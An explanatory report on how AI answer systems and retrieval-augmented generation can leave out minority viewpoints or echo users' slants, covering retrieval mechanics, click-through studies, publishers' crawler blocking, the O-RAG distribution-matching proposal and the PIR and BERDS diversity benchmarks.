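# How AI answer systems can leave out minority views or confirm what users already believe: mechanisms, evidence and proposed audits

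## How an AI system turns many sources into one answer

An AI answer system is a program that answers questions in writing, usually after searching for sources. The best known are Google's AI Overviews, the short summaries that appear above many Google search results. Others include ChatGPT with its search function and Reddit Answers, which draws on posts from the discussion site Reddit. All of them pick a few documents out of a very large number and merge them into one reply, which readers of a search page used to do themselves.

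Merging many sources into one answer does no harm on a settled question, such as the boiling point of ethanol. On a contested question, the answer may leave out views that few people hold or that come from people with little power. It may also give a user who asks a slanted question only material that agrees with the slant.

AI answers reach a very large audience. *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026), Google's May product announcement, reports over 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and over 1 billion for AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search. Google's separate Gemini app had reached 1 billion users by October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). These are company counts, and "users" of AI Overviews may include people who only scrolled past one. Surveys give a better idea of what people do. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon,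 2026) reports that 57% of respondents in a Reuters Institute survey had seen or engaged with an AI answer in a search engine during the past week. It also reports that 38% had used generative AI to get information, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. Most gave speed and ease as the main reason, and only 21% said AI gave them more reliable information than other sources.

News is still a small part of chatbot use. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week and 1% call them their main source. Use is higher on the far left (16%) and far right (15%), which the Institute explains by saying that people in these groups tend to be more interested in news.

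### One question, step by step

Informed people disagree about whether a deaf baby should get a cochlear implant, an electronic device that a surgeon places in the inner ear. Many doctors favour early surgery because children who hear early learn to speak more easily. Many Deaf adults who sign believe that a deaf child needs a sign language first, and that deafness makes a person part of a language community. Others would wait until the child is old enough to decide. A hearing parent might type this question into an answer system.

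Much material is excluded before the parent types a question, because the system can use only its corpus, the collection of documents it can retrieve. According to figures from the firm BuzzStream, cited in Nielsen's *How might the incentives for (news) content to ground AI output … evolve?* (2026), 79% of top news sites block the bots that gather training data for AI models, and 71% also block the bots that fetch pages for AI answers. Nielsen estimates that fewer than 2% of major and medium-size publishers have any agreement with an AI company. Some of what Deaf signers think about implants would be missing for a different reason, because it exists only as signed video or as posts in closed groups, which a system that searches public text will not find.

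Next, a language model usually rewrites the question as one or more search queries. In an example from *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model was asked about the main goals of the Make America Healthy Again Commission, a US government body. It searched for the commission's name plus "goals" and then for the name plus "objectives". These near-synonymous queries will return much the same pages, and neither is aimed at finding the commission's critics. The parent's question could become "cochlear implant infant benefits" or "cochlear implant infant sign language", and much of the answer depends on which query the model uses.

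Some systems skip the search. In tests by Kirsten and colleagues in September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o with an optional search tool consulted an average of 0.4 web pages per question, compared with 8.6 for AI Overviews. GPT-4o answered mostly from what it had learned in training, and nobody can list the sources for that kind of answer.

If the system does search, the next step is retrieval, which picks documents from the corpus for a given question. Many systems do this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained model assigns to pieces of text so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system converts the query into an embedding too, then fetches the passages whose embeddings are closest to it.

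The passages closest to a question may not cover a range of views. The twenty nearest may all be hospital pages that give the same advice in slightly different words, and theorists have begun to describe this loss of breadth formally. A search phrase that presumes one side (a directionally narrow query) also tends to bring back that side. For example, "cochlear implant dangers" is closer to passages about dangers than to passages about benefits.

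In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model writes its answer from documents retrieved for the question. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) describes Google's summaries as close to this design. A custom Gemini model works with Google's existing ranking system and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things.

The system ranks the retrieved pages by relevance, source authority and other signals, then selects from the list, often cutting it severely. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on 11,000 real search questions. A GPT model with web search cited a median of three sources per answer, and AI Overviews, where they appeared, cited seven on average. Suppose one page in ten argues for sign language first. A system that drew three pages at random from a large set would miss that argument 73% of the time, and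 one that drew seven would miss it 48% of the time. Ranking by authority makes a miss more likely if those pages belong to small associations with few links pointing to them.

The model then synthesizes the selected documents into one answer. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports a median length of 67 words for Google's AI summaries. That leaves room for a clause such as "some in the Deaf community disagree", but little room for the reasons behind the disagreement. Finally, the system attaches citations, though a link is weak evidence that a source shaped the text. Huang and colleagues found that forums and social media were reflected less in the summaries than their presence among the citations would suggest.

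### Ten links and one reply

An ordinary search page stops after ranking. The parent sees about ten titles, each with a snippet from the page, and may notice that a hospital and a Deaf association disagree. The parent then decides what to open and whom to believe. An answer system makes those choices before the parent sees anything.

Users of traditional search engines often went no further than the first ten results, or even the first three, according to earlier research cited by Kirsten and colleagues. The best evidence on what an AI summary changes comes from a randomised experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), which used a browser extension to follow the searches of 1,065 people in the United States for two weeks. For some participants, the extension silently removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. On searches that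 would trigger an overview, participants who saw it clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for those from whom it was hidden. In a later summary with slightly revised figures, Agarwal and Sen put the fall in clicks at 39.8% and found no measurable gain in how easily users felt they could find information.

The overview does reduce visits to sources. But even without an AI overview, people averaged only 0.61 clicks per search, so few were comparing a hospital's page with a Deaf association's. The overview makes such comparisons harder by pushing the links, and ten snippets in the publishers' own words, further down the page.

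Observational data also show fewer clicks on ordinary results when a page has an AI summary. Pew Research Center followed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Participants clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. Google shows summaries more often for long queries and for questions, so the difference could have come from the type of search. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) used a statistical model to account for the form of the query and each user's habits, and the difference remained.

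Two other figures that circulate need careful reading. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an analysis in which as many as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click through to a website. That total does not isolate the effect of AI. In Pew's data from a year earlier, around two thirds of searches already ended with the user staying on Google or leaving without following a result. The Reuters Institute found that 4% of people often or always click through to news sources from chatbots, against 19% from search engines. Both percentages include non-users, and only 9% of the sample used chatbots for news at all, so nearly half of those who did said they often or always click through.

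Answer systems may also widen the range of sources, because they can process far more pages than a person will open. Kirsten and colleagues found that 53% of the web domains behind AI Overviews were missing from the top ten ordinary results for the same query, and 27% from the top hundred. However, more sources did not reliably bring more content. On queries where the engines shared few concepts, ordinary Google results covered the largest median share of concepts (0.60), ahead of AI Overviews (0.51) and GPT-4o with optional search (0.47). A "concept" in that study is a topic the text touches on, so an answer can cover sign language and still leave out the views of people who would put it first.

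### Minority and marginalised viewpoints

Here, a viewpoint means a position on a contested question together with the reasons or experience behind it. For example, the position "wait with the implant" is a viewpoint when it comes with the argument that operating on an infant takes the decision away from that person.

A minority viewpoint is one that a small share of a stated population holds, or that a small share of a corpus expresses. The population has to be stated because the view that deaf children should learn sign language first, for example, may well be a minority view among hearing parents and a majority view among Deaf adults who sign. Anyone who judges an answer therefore has to choose which of these groups, if either, to use as the baseline. A marginalised viewpoint is one held by people with little power or visibility, however many they are.

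Rare views are often marginalised, but not always. In 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Few people outside the industry shared that view, but its holders had plenty of lawyers, advertising and press attention. Money can also buy a place in AI answers. Nielsen describes public relations and marketing firms investing in "answer engine optimization", which means writing and formatting pages so that AI systems pick them up. A common view can also be marginalised, as opposition to apartheid was in South Africa, where Black South Africans made up most of the population but had no vote for the national parliament.

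A rule that protects every rare view would therefore help the tobacco executives. Giving each view space in proportion to the number of web pages supporting it would underrepresent large groups that publish little.

### Erasure and confirmation

The worry about one-sided information is older than AI answers. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought the term "echo chamber" into debates about the internet with the book *Republic.com* (2001). In an echo chamber, a person meets mostly views they already hold. Sunstein was concerned that people would use the internet to seek out such views, and that like-minded people who talk mainly to one another drift towards more extreme positions. Ten years later, in *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the activist Eli Pariser argued that software was making this selection for people. Pariser told of two friends who searched Google for "BP" during the Deepwater Horizon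 oil spill. One got investment information, and the other got news of the spill. Though only an anecdote, the story popularized the idea of a filter bubble, a selection of material that an algorithm has fitted to one person without that person's knowledge.

Answer systems confirm what users already believe when the wording of a question carries a slant and retrieval brings back mainly material that agrees with it. Two people with opposite leanings then get different answers. Recent product changes give these systems more information that may reflect a user's views. Queries in Google's AI Mode run about three times longer than traditional searches, Kanchwala reports in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, and a longer question has more room for the asker's assumptions. In May 2026 Google also extended the use of personal data in Search to nearly 200 countries, according to the trade site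 PPC Land (2026). Chatbots could also have the opposite effect. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* describes both the risk that they reinforce beliefs and the chance that they show people a wider range of perspectives.

Viewpoint erasure, the loss of a viewpoint between the corpus and the answer, can occur without slant or personal data. All users of a given system who ask the question get the same narrow reply, including the people whose view is missing. However, Huang and colleagues found that the hundred domains cited most by the search-enabled GPT model overlapped only 24% with the hundred cited most by AI Overviews. They coined the term "answer bubble" for when the same question gets structurally different answers on different platforms.

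A remedy for one failure can feed the other. Imagine 1,000 parents asking about implants, of whom 700 already lean towards early surgery, 250 towards sign language first and 50 towards waiting. Four systems could serve them:

| What the system shows | Views that reach at least one reader | Readers who meet a view they do not hold |
|---|---|---|
| Early surgery only, to everyone | 1 of 3 | 300 |
| To each reader, the view they already lean towards | 3 of 3 | 0 |
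| Early surgery and sign language first, to everyone | 2 of 3 | 1,000 |
| All three views, to everyone | 3 of 3 | 1,000 |

To restore the views missing from the first system, a designer might tailor answers to each reader's background. That produces the second system, which keeps every view but shows no reader an opposing one. A designer might then try to break up these echo chambers by giving everyone the same two-sided answer. That produces the third system, where the answer doesn't mention waiting to any of the 1,000 parents, including the 50 who favoured it.

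The fourth system avoids both failures, so the two goals are logically compatible and conflict only because space is limited. This works only if the retrieval step has found the third view and the answer has room for it. Dividing 67 words equally among three viewpoints gives each about 22, which is enough to state a position but seldom enough to describe the experience behind it.

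## Why retrieval can drop minority views: the theory and a first test

A third view can reach the parent only if retrieval finds it, and nothing in the usual design rewards finding it. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) argues that this is because engineers build RAG for questions with one right answer, such as "What is the corporate tax rate in the United States?" For that question, a good system should ignore pages that contradict the official figure. But if someone asks "What do small business owners think about the current tax policy?", the answer has to describe their disagreement, and a system that treats it as noise gets the answer wrong.

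To support their argument, Agrawal and colleagues surveyed 36 datasets, dating from 2013 to 2025, that researchers use to evaluate such systems. Only one, OpinioRAG, tests how well a system summarises opinions. Two others, PIR and BERDS, test whether retrieval finds more than one perspective. Nearly all the rest assume that a correct answer exists. The count makes their evidence look slightly stronger than it is, because the list includes general exams such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no retrieval. But developers tune their systems to benchmarks, and at least one recent benchmark, RAGuard, treats disagreement as something to remove, using Reddit discussions as examples of misinformation that a system should resist.

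The usual quality scores also fail to detect missing views. Agrawal and colleagues wrote a sample answer about the qualities a start-up's chief executive needs, which praises assertiveness and competitive drive but never mentions empathy or collaboration. They argue that it would score very well on measures such as faithfulness, which checks whether the retrieved text supports the answer. They report no scores for it, but their reasoning is sound, because checking an answer against the retrieved documents cannot reveal a view that retrieval left out.

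### Ignorance and disagreement

Statisticians call uncertainty *epistemic* when it comes from a lack of knowledge, which more evidence can reduce, and *aleatoric* when it comes from real variation, which more evidence can only measure better. For example, uncertainty about how much earlier children speak if they get a cochlear implant in their first year is epistemic. But surgeons, hearing parents and Deaf adults also disagree about what a family should do, and that variation is aleatoric. A million more documents would give readers a more exact idea of how many people hold each view, but the disagreement would remain.

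Agrawal and colleagues put this in terms of what happens as a corpus grows. On a factual question, the probabilities that a system assigns to the possible states of the world narrow to a single point, the true one. On an opinion question, they settle into the distribution of opinions in the population. Standard RAG, on their account, aims for the greatest information gain:

information gain = H(Y | q) − H(Y | q, R)

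Here q is the question, Y the answer, R the set of retrieved documents, and H is entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread over the possible answers. The gain is greatest when the documents leave only one possible answer. On an opinion question, five documents that all agree would therefore score better than five that reflect the real split. Actual retrievers rank passages by similarity and do not compute this quantity, so the formula is best read as a description of what the benchmarks reward.

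The distinction between factual questions and matters of opinion is hard to apply in practice. Agrawal and colleagues point out that a question about postage for small parcels may bring back sellers' complaints about rate rises alongside the official price list. A more awkward case is a factual question on which people hold strong opinions, such as whether vaccines cause autism. A system that carefully preserved the spread of those opinions would mislead its users. The theory includes no rule for deciding which questions count as matters of opinion, so somebody has to make that judgement.

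### The distance between a sample and a corpus

Anyone who says that a set of documents misrepresents a corpus needs a way to measure by how much. Agrawal and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance. Picture the opinions in the corpus as piles of earth along a line, one pile for each position, with taller piles where more documents stand. The retrieved documents form a second row of piles. The distance is the least work it takes to turn one row into the other, where work means the amount of earth times how far it travels. In general form:

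Wₚ(P, Q) = ( inf over γ of ∫ |x − y|ᵖ dγ(x, y) )^(1/p)

P and Q are the two distributions, γ is a plan for moving the earth, and "inf" selects the cheapest plan. With p = 1 the cost of a move grows in proportion to its length. With p = 2 long moves cost disproportionately more. When all positions lie on one line at equal intervals, the case p = 1 reduces to a sum, which Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, a follow-up from the same company, use to choose documents:

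W₁(P, Q) = Δs × Σ |F(sᵢ) − G(sᵢ)|

Δs is the interval between neighbouring positions, and F(sᵢ) and G(sᵢ) are the shares of P and Q that lie at or below position sᵢ. This measure is useful because it accounts for the order of the positions. Mistaking a furious hotel guest for a delighted one counts as a larger error than mistaking a furious guest for an irritated one, whereas measures that treat positions as unordered categories give both errors the same weight.

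Suppose that 80% of the documents in a corpus favour early implant surgery (+1) and 20% oppose it (−1), and that a system draws five of them at random, with replacement. The chance that all five favour surgery, leaving out the opposing view, is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If each majority document is twice as likely to be drawn as each minority document, perhaps because hospital pages rank higher, each draw favours surgery with probability 160/180, and the chance that all five do rises to 55%.

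| Documents for and against surgery | W₁ from the corpus | Chance in a random draw | Chance if majority documents are twice as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 0.4 | 33% | 55% |
| 4 and 1 | 0 | 41% | 35% |
| 3 and 2 | 0.4 | 20% | 9% |
| 2 or fewer, and 3 or more | 0.8 or more | 6% | 1% |

The first and third rows have the same distance, 0.4, even though the 5–0 draw leaves out the minority and the 3–2 draw doubles its share. The share of opponents is 0.2 too low in the 5–0 draw and 0.2 too high in the 3–2 draw, and in both cases that 0.2 must be moved two units along the scale. W₂ does not distinguish the draws either, because it is 0.89 for both.

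Averaging W₁ over many draws conceals even more. The mean is 0.26 for the random system and 0.27 for the one that favours the majority. An evaluation that reported only this mean would make the two systems look practically equal, although one loses the minority in a third of its draws and the other in more than half.

Drawing more documents lowers the chance of missing the opponents, but slowly. Getting it below 5% takes 14 random documents, or 26 if the majority has its two-to-one advantage. With seven documents, the average number of sources that Huang and colleagues counted in AI Overviews, the chance is 21% if the draw is random and 44% if the majority has that advantage.

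### Coverage, fidelity and fairness

Agrawal and colleagues combine three aims in a single quantity, which a system should make as small as possible:

L = W₂(P, R) + α × W₂(P, A) + β × max over g of Δ(g)

P now stands for the opinions in the population, R for those in the retrieved documents, and A for those a reader would infer from the finished answer. The weights α and β set how much the second and third terms count.

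Agrawal and colleagues call the first term coverage. They use the word for a distance, so lower is better, whereas elsewhere it usually means the share of distinct viewpoints on a question that appear in a retrieved set or an answer. The second term, fidelity, is included because a system can retrieve both sides of the implant debate and still write that experts recommend early surgery. The third, fairness, compares the views of a group g across the corpus with the views in the retrieved documents from that group, and counts only the group with the largest difference.

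Minimising the first term alone can mean leaving out a minority view entirely. Suppose opponents of early surgery wrote only 5% of the corpus. A set of five documents that all favour surgery is 0.1 from the corpus in W₁, while a set with one opponent is 0.3 from it. A system that minimised this distance would therefore always leave the opponents out, and it would do the same to any minority below 10% of the corpus when choosing five documents. Agrawal and colleagues respond to the objection that such a system would amplify fringe views by saying that they want views represented in proportion to their prevalence, but in a small set the closest possible match to a small proportion is often zero.

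The fairness term could bring such a group back in, provided someone has named the group in advance and can tell which documents its members wrote. But the term fails when a group is missing entirely, which is when it is most needed. If retrieval returns nothing from Deaf adults who sign, there is no distribution of their retrieved opinions to compare, so Δ(g) has no value. A working version would need a separate rule for absent groups. An earlier formula in the paper also subtracts an entropy bonus, which would at least rank a 3–2 draw above a 5–0 one, but the final objective omits it.

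Agrawal and colleagues say that optimising the objective directly would take too much computation, and that the objective assumes opinions don't change over time and the corpus is a fair sample of the population. Their system approximates only the first term.

### Variety without disagreement

Tools for making search results less repetitive might also bring in opposing views. The best known is Maximal Marginal Relevance (MMR), which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed in 1998. It picks documents one at a time, scoring each candidate by its weighted similarity to the question minus its weighted similarity to the most similar document already picked.

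Agrawal and colleagues object that opposite opinions on one subject often use the same words, so their embeddings lie close together and the penalty lowers the score of the document that a balanced answer needs. In an example with invented numbers, a system has already picked the passage "Early implants help deaf children learn language". It scores each remaining passage as half its similarity to the question minus half its similarity to the first passage. "Early implants do not help deaf children learn language" has similarities of 0.90 and 0.95, so it scores 0.45 − 0.475 = −0.025. "Insurers usually pay for early implants" has similarities of 0.70 and 0.60, so it scores 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05 and the system picks it instead.

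Real embedding models behave much like this. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, gave three models a claim and an instruction to find arguments for or against it. Of the arguments returned by the best model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% were on the right topic but the wrong side. Deleting the word that carried the stance, such as "rejecting", barely changed the similarity scores. A reranker, a slower model that processes the question and a document together, lowered the error only to 38.5%.

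Further training can partly fix this fault. When Sparacino and colleagues trained the same model on pairs of opposed arguments, the error on held-out examples fell to 2%. But on a second set of arguments, the share that took the right side of the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%, because the model had come to rely too heavily on words like "supports" and "refutes".

MMR has had mixed results. Thakur and colleagues found that it made no difference on a forum for Amazon sellers. It brought the retrieved opinions closer to those in the corpus by 36% for hotel reviews and 28% for car reviews, but much of the added variety came from off-topic documents. The share of retrieved documents about the subject of the question fell from 40% to 14% for hotels and from 27% to 11% for cars.

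If embeddings hardly register which side a passage takes, there is little reason for them to favour the majority's side. A neutrally worded question should then retrieve both camps roughly in proportion, which matches the 33% column of the table, not the 55% column. Any further tilt towards the majority would have to come from something other than stance, such as ranking by authority, a slant in the query, or a difference in vocabulary. Deaf writers often discuss "language deprivation", for example, a phrase that few hearing parents would think to type. The theory explains why training doesn't reward a retriever for including minority views, but it explains much less about what makes those views less likely to be retrieved. When the retrieved set is small, chance alone accounts for many of the omissions.

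### The test on seller forums and hotel reviews

To show that the problem is measurable, Agrawal and colleagues built a system called Opinion-Aware RAG (O-RAG). Before anyone asks a question, a language model records which subjects each document discusses, how positive or negative each opinion is, how strongly the writer states it and what evidence the writer offers. It also records any details it can find about the author, such as the size of the business. A document that covers several subjects becomes a separate document for each, with the labels stored in the text. An ordinary search then runs over this enriched collection. The researchers compared O-RAG with a plain index of the same material.

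They tested it on six months of posts from an e-commerce forum (more than 10,000 documents by about 8,000 sellers) and on 6,256 public reviews of hotels in Las Vegas, Bangkok and Honolulu. They asked both systems 105 questions about 19 subjects, all chosen because opinions on them were mixed. They acknowledge that this choice may overstate the gains.

The sentiment of the documents O-RAG retrieved, scored from −30 to +30, was distributed more like that of the corpus in every case. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions fell by 18% on the forum, from 8.87 to 7.24, and by 24%, 40% and 48% for the three hotels. Five people then compared the systems' answers to the 48 forum questions without knowing which system had written each one. They preferred O-RAG's answer in 79.2% of the pairs (95% confidence interval 65.0% to 89.5%).

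The judges were colleagues of the researchers, and they only had to choose which answer better reflected a diverse and holistic range of opinions. Their preference is evidence that the answers looked more varied, but it doesn't show whether a reader would get the right idea of how many sellers held each view, which the fidelity term requires.

A lower distance does not by itself mean that fewer minority views went missing, as the 5–0 and 3–2 draws illustrate. The spread of sentiment among the retrieved forum documents is more encouraging. Its standard deviation rose from 9.12 with the plain index to 11.56 with O-RAG, so the set extended further towards the extremes. Part of that increase, however, came from better search, since 35.4% of the documents O-RAG retrieved mentioned the subject of the question, against 24.8% for the plain index. Among the documents that did mention it, the spread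 rose by 16%, compared with 26.8% overall. A comparison with a random sample of on-topic documents would have helped, because any small sample lies some distance from its corpus by chance.

The researchers expected O-RAG to draw on a wider range of sellers than the plain index, but on the forum it drew on a narrower one. Its retrieved documents represented 68.1% of the categories of business size, compared with 78.3% for the plain index, and 75.6% of the categories of selling experience, compared with 81.2%. The researchers suggest that the plain index reached many kinds of seller by returning off-topic posts. When only on-topic documents were counted, O-RAG had higher coverage of both business size (47.0% compared with 42.9%) and selling experience (53.3% compared with 40.5%). Their explanation is plausible, but O-RAG also returned about seven on-topic documents per question while the plain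 index returned five, and more documents will usually represent more kinds of author whatever the method.

It is also unclear how much the opinion labels contributed. Agrawal and colleagues tested a version that split documents by subject without adding labels. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing the extraction, splitting alone produced a wider spread of sentiment (13.1) than the full system (11.56). With Mistral Large, splitting alone gave a little over half of the full system's gain. With both models, the labels did help retrieve a wider range of emotions, such as frustration or hope. A large part of the improvement therefore came from splitting alone, which separates, for example, a seller's complaint about fees from the same seller's praise for the moderators.

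The wording of the question mattered too. O-RAG widened the spread of sentiment least for questions about people's experiences, by 6.2%, compared with 38.9% for questions about business impact. Questions about experiences already had the widest spread in the plain index, so asking what has happened to people, as well as what they think, may be a simple way to get a broader set of documents.

### Whether the model can fill the gap

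A sceptic can reply that none of this matters much if the language model is good enough, because it learned about the implant debate in training and can mention the Deaf community's objections even when all the retrieved pages come from hospitals. Agrawal and colleagues themselves give an example. In January 2026 they asked ChatGPT what small business owners think about tax policy, and its answer included both support for permanent tax cuts and complaints about complexity and favours for large firms.

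They respond that a model "can only reason over what it receives", and that their judges noticed the difference in the finished answers. They add that a reader of the ChatGPT answer cannot know whether its balance reflects the sources or merely a trained tendency to sound even-handed.

The first part of that claim is too strong, because a model also has what it learned in training, and many current systems can search again when the first results look thin. The experiment did not test a model told to look for missing sides. It shows only that one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not make up for the poorer set of documents when it wrote answers from both sets.

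How far a model can compensate probably depends on the question. Books and newspapers have covered the implant debate for decades, so a strong model can probably reproduce the main positions. It will have much less information about what sellers think of a forum's moderators, or what the residents of one town think of a new road. Even on implants, a model writing from memory can state the Deaf position more easily than it can give a particular person's account of growing up without a sign language, and such accounts most need a source.

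### Views lost before retrieval starts

Both O-RAG and WARP use the mix of views in the corpus as their target. Suppose the public splits 60 to 40 on a question, but the documents a system can reach split 80 to 20. A retriever that matches this corpus perfectly has a distance of zero, yet it shows the minority view at half its share of the public. Thakur and colleagues warn that faithfully matching a biased sample can give the result false authority.

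One source of such bias is that publishers block AI crawlers, usually through robots.txt, a text file in which a website lists the automated visitors it does not want. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) examined these files on thousands of news sites graded by the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check. Of the reputable sites with such a file, 60.0% blocked at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023. The figure for misinformation sites was 9.1%. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reuters and Time now block every AI bot they have not specifically approved.

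Crawlers' access to outlets also varies with the outlets' politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* that 58% of politically neutral outlets restrict crawlers, while only 4.1% of right-leaning outlets block OpenAI's. Zhu (2026) studied 9,611 publishers in *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons* and likewise found that those at the ideological extremes were easier for crawlers to reach than those in the centre.

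Blocking crawlers causes a different distortion from the one Agrawal and colleagues describe. It removes mainstream reporting first, so fringe sources tend to make up a larger share of what a system can read. The effect on marginalised groups is harder to guess, because these studies sort outlets by accuracy and political leaning, not by the community they serve. A small Deaf association may have no policy on crawlers, which would leave its pages open to them while newspapers that might have interviewed its members block access.

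A block doesn't always keep a publisher out of answers, either. Some of the rules apply only to training crawlers. Zhu found that the most accurate outlets restricted a company's training crawlers more often than its search crawlers, by 18 percentage points. That gap narrowed after the network company Cloudflare introduced a one-click blocking tool in July 2024, as more of these outlets restricted search crawlers too. Crawlers can also ignore robots.txt, which is only a request. PPC Land reports that about 70% of ChatGPT's citations in the BuzzStream data came from sites that block its retrieval bots. Some of those pages may have reached ChatGPT through another company's search index or a syndicated copy.

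IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), an analysis by a British think tank, put 100 news queries to four AI tools and found similarly uneven use of the BBC, which has tried to keep AI companies away from its content. The BBC was missing entirely from the answers of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, but was a source for 52.5% of the AI Overviews and 36% of Perplexity's answers. In City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, OpenAI said that it respects the choice of publishers who do not want to appear. The *Guardian*, which has a licensing agreement, appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers. The licence may not explain this, because the *Guardian* was also Gemini's most common source, at 53%. The sample is small, and only 61 of the queries produced an AI Overview. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, reports from the same research that a single news brand received, on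 average, 34% of each tool's journalistic citations.

Licences can also give some companies access to a whole body of opinion that others can't use. 404 Media reported in 2024 that Google had become the only search engine showing new results from Reddit, after paying for the right to use Reddit's posts in AI training, but Engadget's *AI search engines that don’t pay up can’t index Reddit content* found that Brave still had access. Reddit said that Google's rivals had not accepted its conditions on AI training. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Reddit now blocks most crawlers and expects AI companies to take out licences like Google's and OpenAI's.

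Losing Reddit is a serious problem for a system meant to include ordinary people's views, because so much first-hand experience is posted there. Klonick and DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, mention users comparing their chemotherapy. They also report that a licence guarantees little. OpenAI has one for Reddit, but Reddit's share of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers fell from 3.83% to about 0.5% within days in August 2026, and nobody outside the company knows why. Other sources may never be open to more than one developer. That same month, Google won a bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines' internal records, including some 100 million emails, with a bid of $10 million. The sale was not yet final when Klonick and DiResta wrote, and Google would use the records to improve its products and models, not as pages to cite.

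The reachable web is likely to shrink further. *Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos* (ykevinzhang, 2026) describes a move by Reddit to limit its posts to logged-in users. *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping* (CNA, 2026) reports a plan to give publishers one standard instruction in place of the separate commands they now write for each bot. If publishers respond as they did to Cloudflare's button, more of them will close their pages to search as well as to training.

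## Benchmark tests of retrievers and language models

A retriever can miss a view that is in the corpus. Researchers measure how often retrievers find such views with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks need no human users, so a team can test many models on the same questions. Two benchmarks from 2024, PIR and BERDS, test whether retrieval finds more than one side of an issue.

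### Finding both sides of a question

*Beyond Relevance* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces PIR, a benchmark built from six existing datasets of arguments, news, ambiguous questions, fact-checks and stories. It has 7,494 queries and 10,286 texts to search. Each query combines a subject with a perspective. For example, one query is for a claim that supports military recruitment in schools, and another is for a claim that opposes it. No text is a correct result for both, so a retriever that ignores the word "opposes" will fail one of them.

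A retriever succeeds on a query if the right text is among its first five results. The benchmark's score, p-recall, averages success over the perspectives on each subject and then over all subjects. A retriever that always found the supporting claim and never the opposing one would score 50%. The best of the six models that Zhao and colleagues tested, a version of SimCSE, averaged 44.3% across the datasets. BM25, an older method that matches words instead of embeddings, averaged 35.8%.

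PIR's best-known figure, 58.5%, comes from a separate test on the debate arguments. Zhao and colleagues removed the perspective from each query and checked which side the top result took. Half the texts supported the claim and half opposed it, but the top result supported it 58.5% of the time, averaged over the six models. The shares given for one model, TART, add up to 107.5%, but leaving it out only raises the average to 59.0%.

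Zhao and colleagues call the shortened queries neutral, but a query such as "It should be allowed to have military recruitment in schools" takes a side. Texts that agree with it are likely to repeat its wording, so the 58.5% may reflect a preference for whatever the query asserts. It can't show a preference for the majority, because the two sides were equal in number. The preference is also weak. If five results each independently had a 58.5% chance of being supportive, all five would be supportive 7% of the time, compared with 3% for a retriever with no preference.

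BERDS sets a harder task, because five results must together cover every perspective listed for a question. Chen and Choi (2024), in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, collected about 3,200 questions from a debate website, a set of paired arguments and US opinion surveys. A typical question is "Will ChatGPT do more harm than good?" Each question has an average of 2.3 perspectives, most of them written by GPT-4. The retrievers searched three corpora, all cut into 100-word passages: Wikipedia, a web snapshot called Sphere with 906 million passages, and the top 100 Google results for each question.

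Matching words can't establish whether a passage supports a view, so Chen and Choi trained a language model to judge this. It agreed with human labels in 87.6% of cases, about as often as a second person did (85.2%). A retriever succeeds on a question only if the five passages it returns contain all the question's perspectives. The best retriever, NV-Embed-v2, succeeded on 39.5% of questions with Sphere, 35.4% with the Google pages and 17.9% with Wikipedia.

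The missing views were usually in the corpus, but the retrievers did not rank them in the top five. When Chen and Choi pooled the first hundred results from each of the other retrievers, they found every perspective for 89% of the questions on Sphere, 81% on the Google pages and 63% on Wikipedia, the only corpus seriously short of material.

In the set of paired arguments, every question has exactly two perspectives, and 70% of the passages that NV-Embed-v2 retrieved from Sphere contained at least one of them. Both sides appeared for 44% of questions. By a rough calculation, they would have appeared for about 77% if the relevant passages had been split evenly between the sides and each passage had been independent of the others. A split of 84 to 16 would produce the 44% figure, though part of the shortfall may come from questions with few relevant passages.

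Every retriever Chen and Choi examined for bias returned only the supporting side more often than only the opposing side. When they replaced the question with a statement for one side, the results shifted towards that side. They call this "retriever sycophancy", although a retriever only matches text and does not try to please the user.

The same tendency suggests a remedy of running a separate search for each side. Chen and Choi had GPT-4 write several perspectives on each question, searched for each one and merged the results. Coverage rose slightly in six of eight combinations of retriever and corpus. The largest rise, for BM25 on the Google pages, was from 21.6% to 25.0%. Reranking with MMR, which penalises passages similar to those already chosen, helped in four of the eight.

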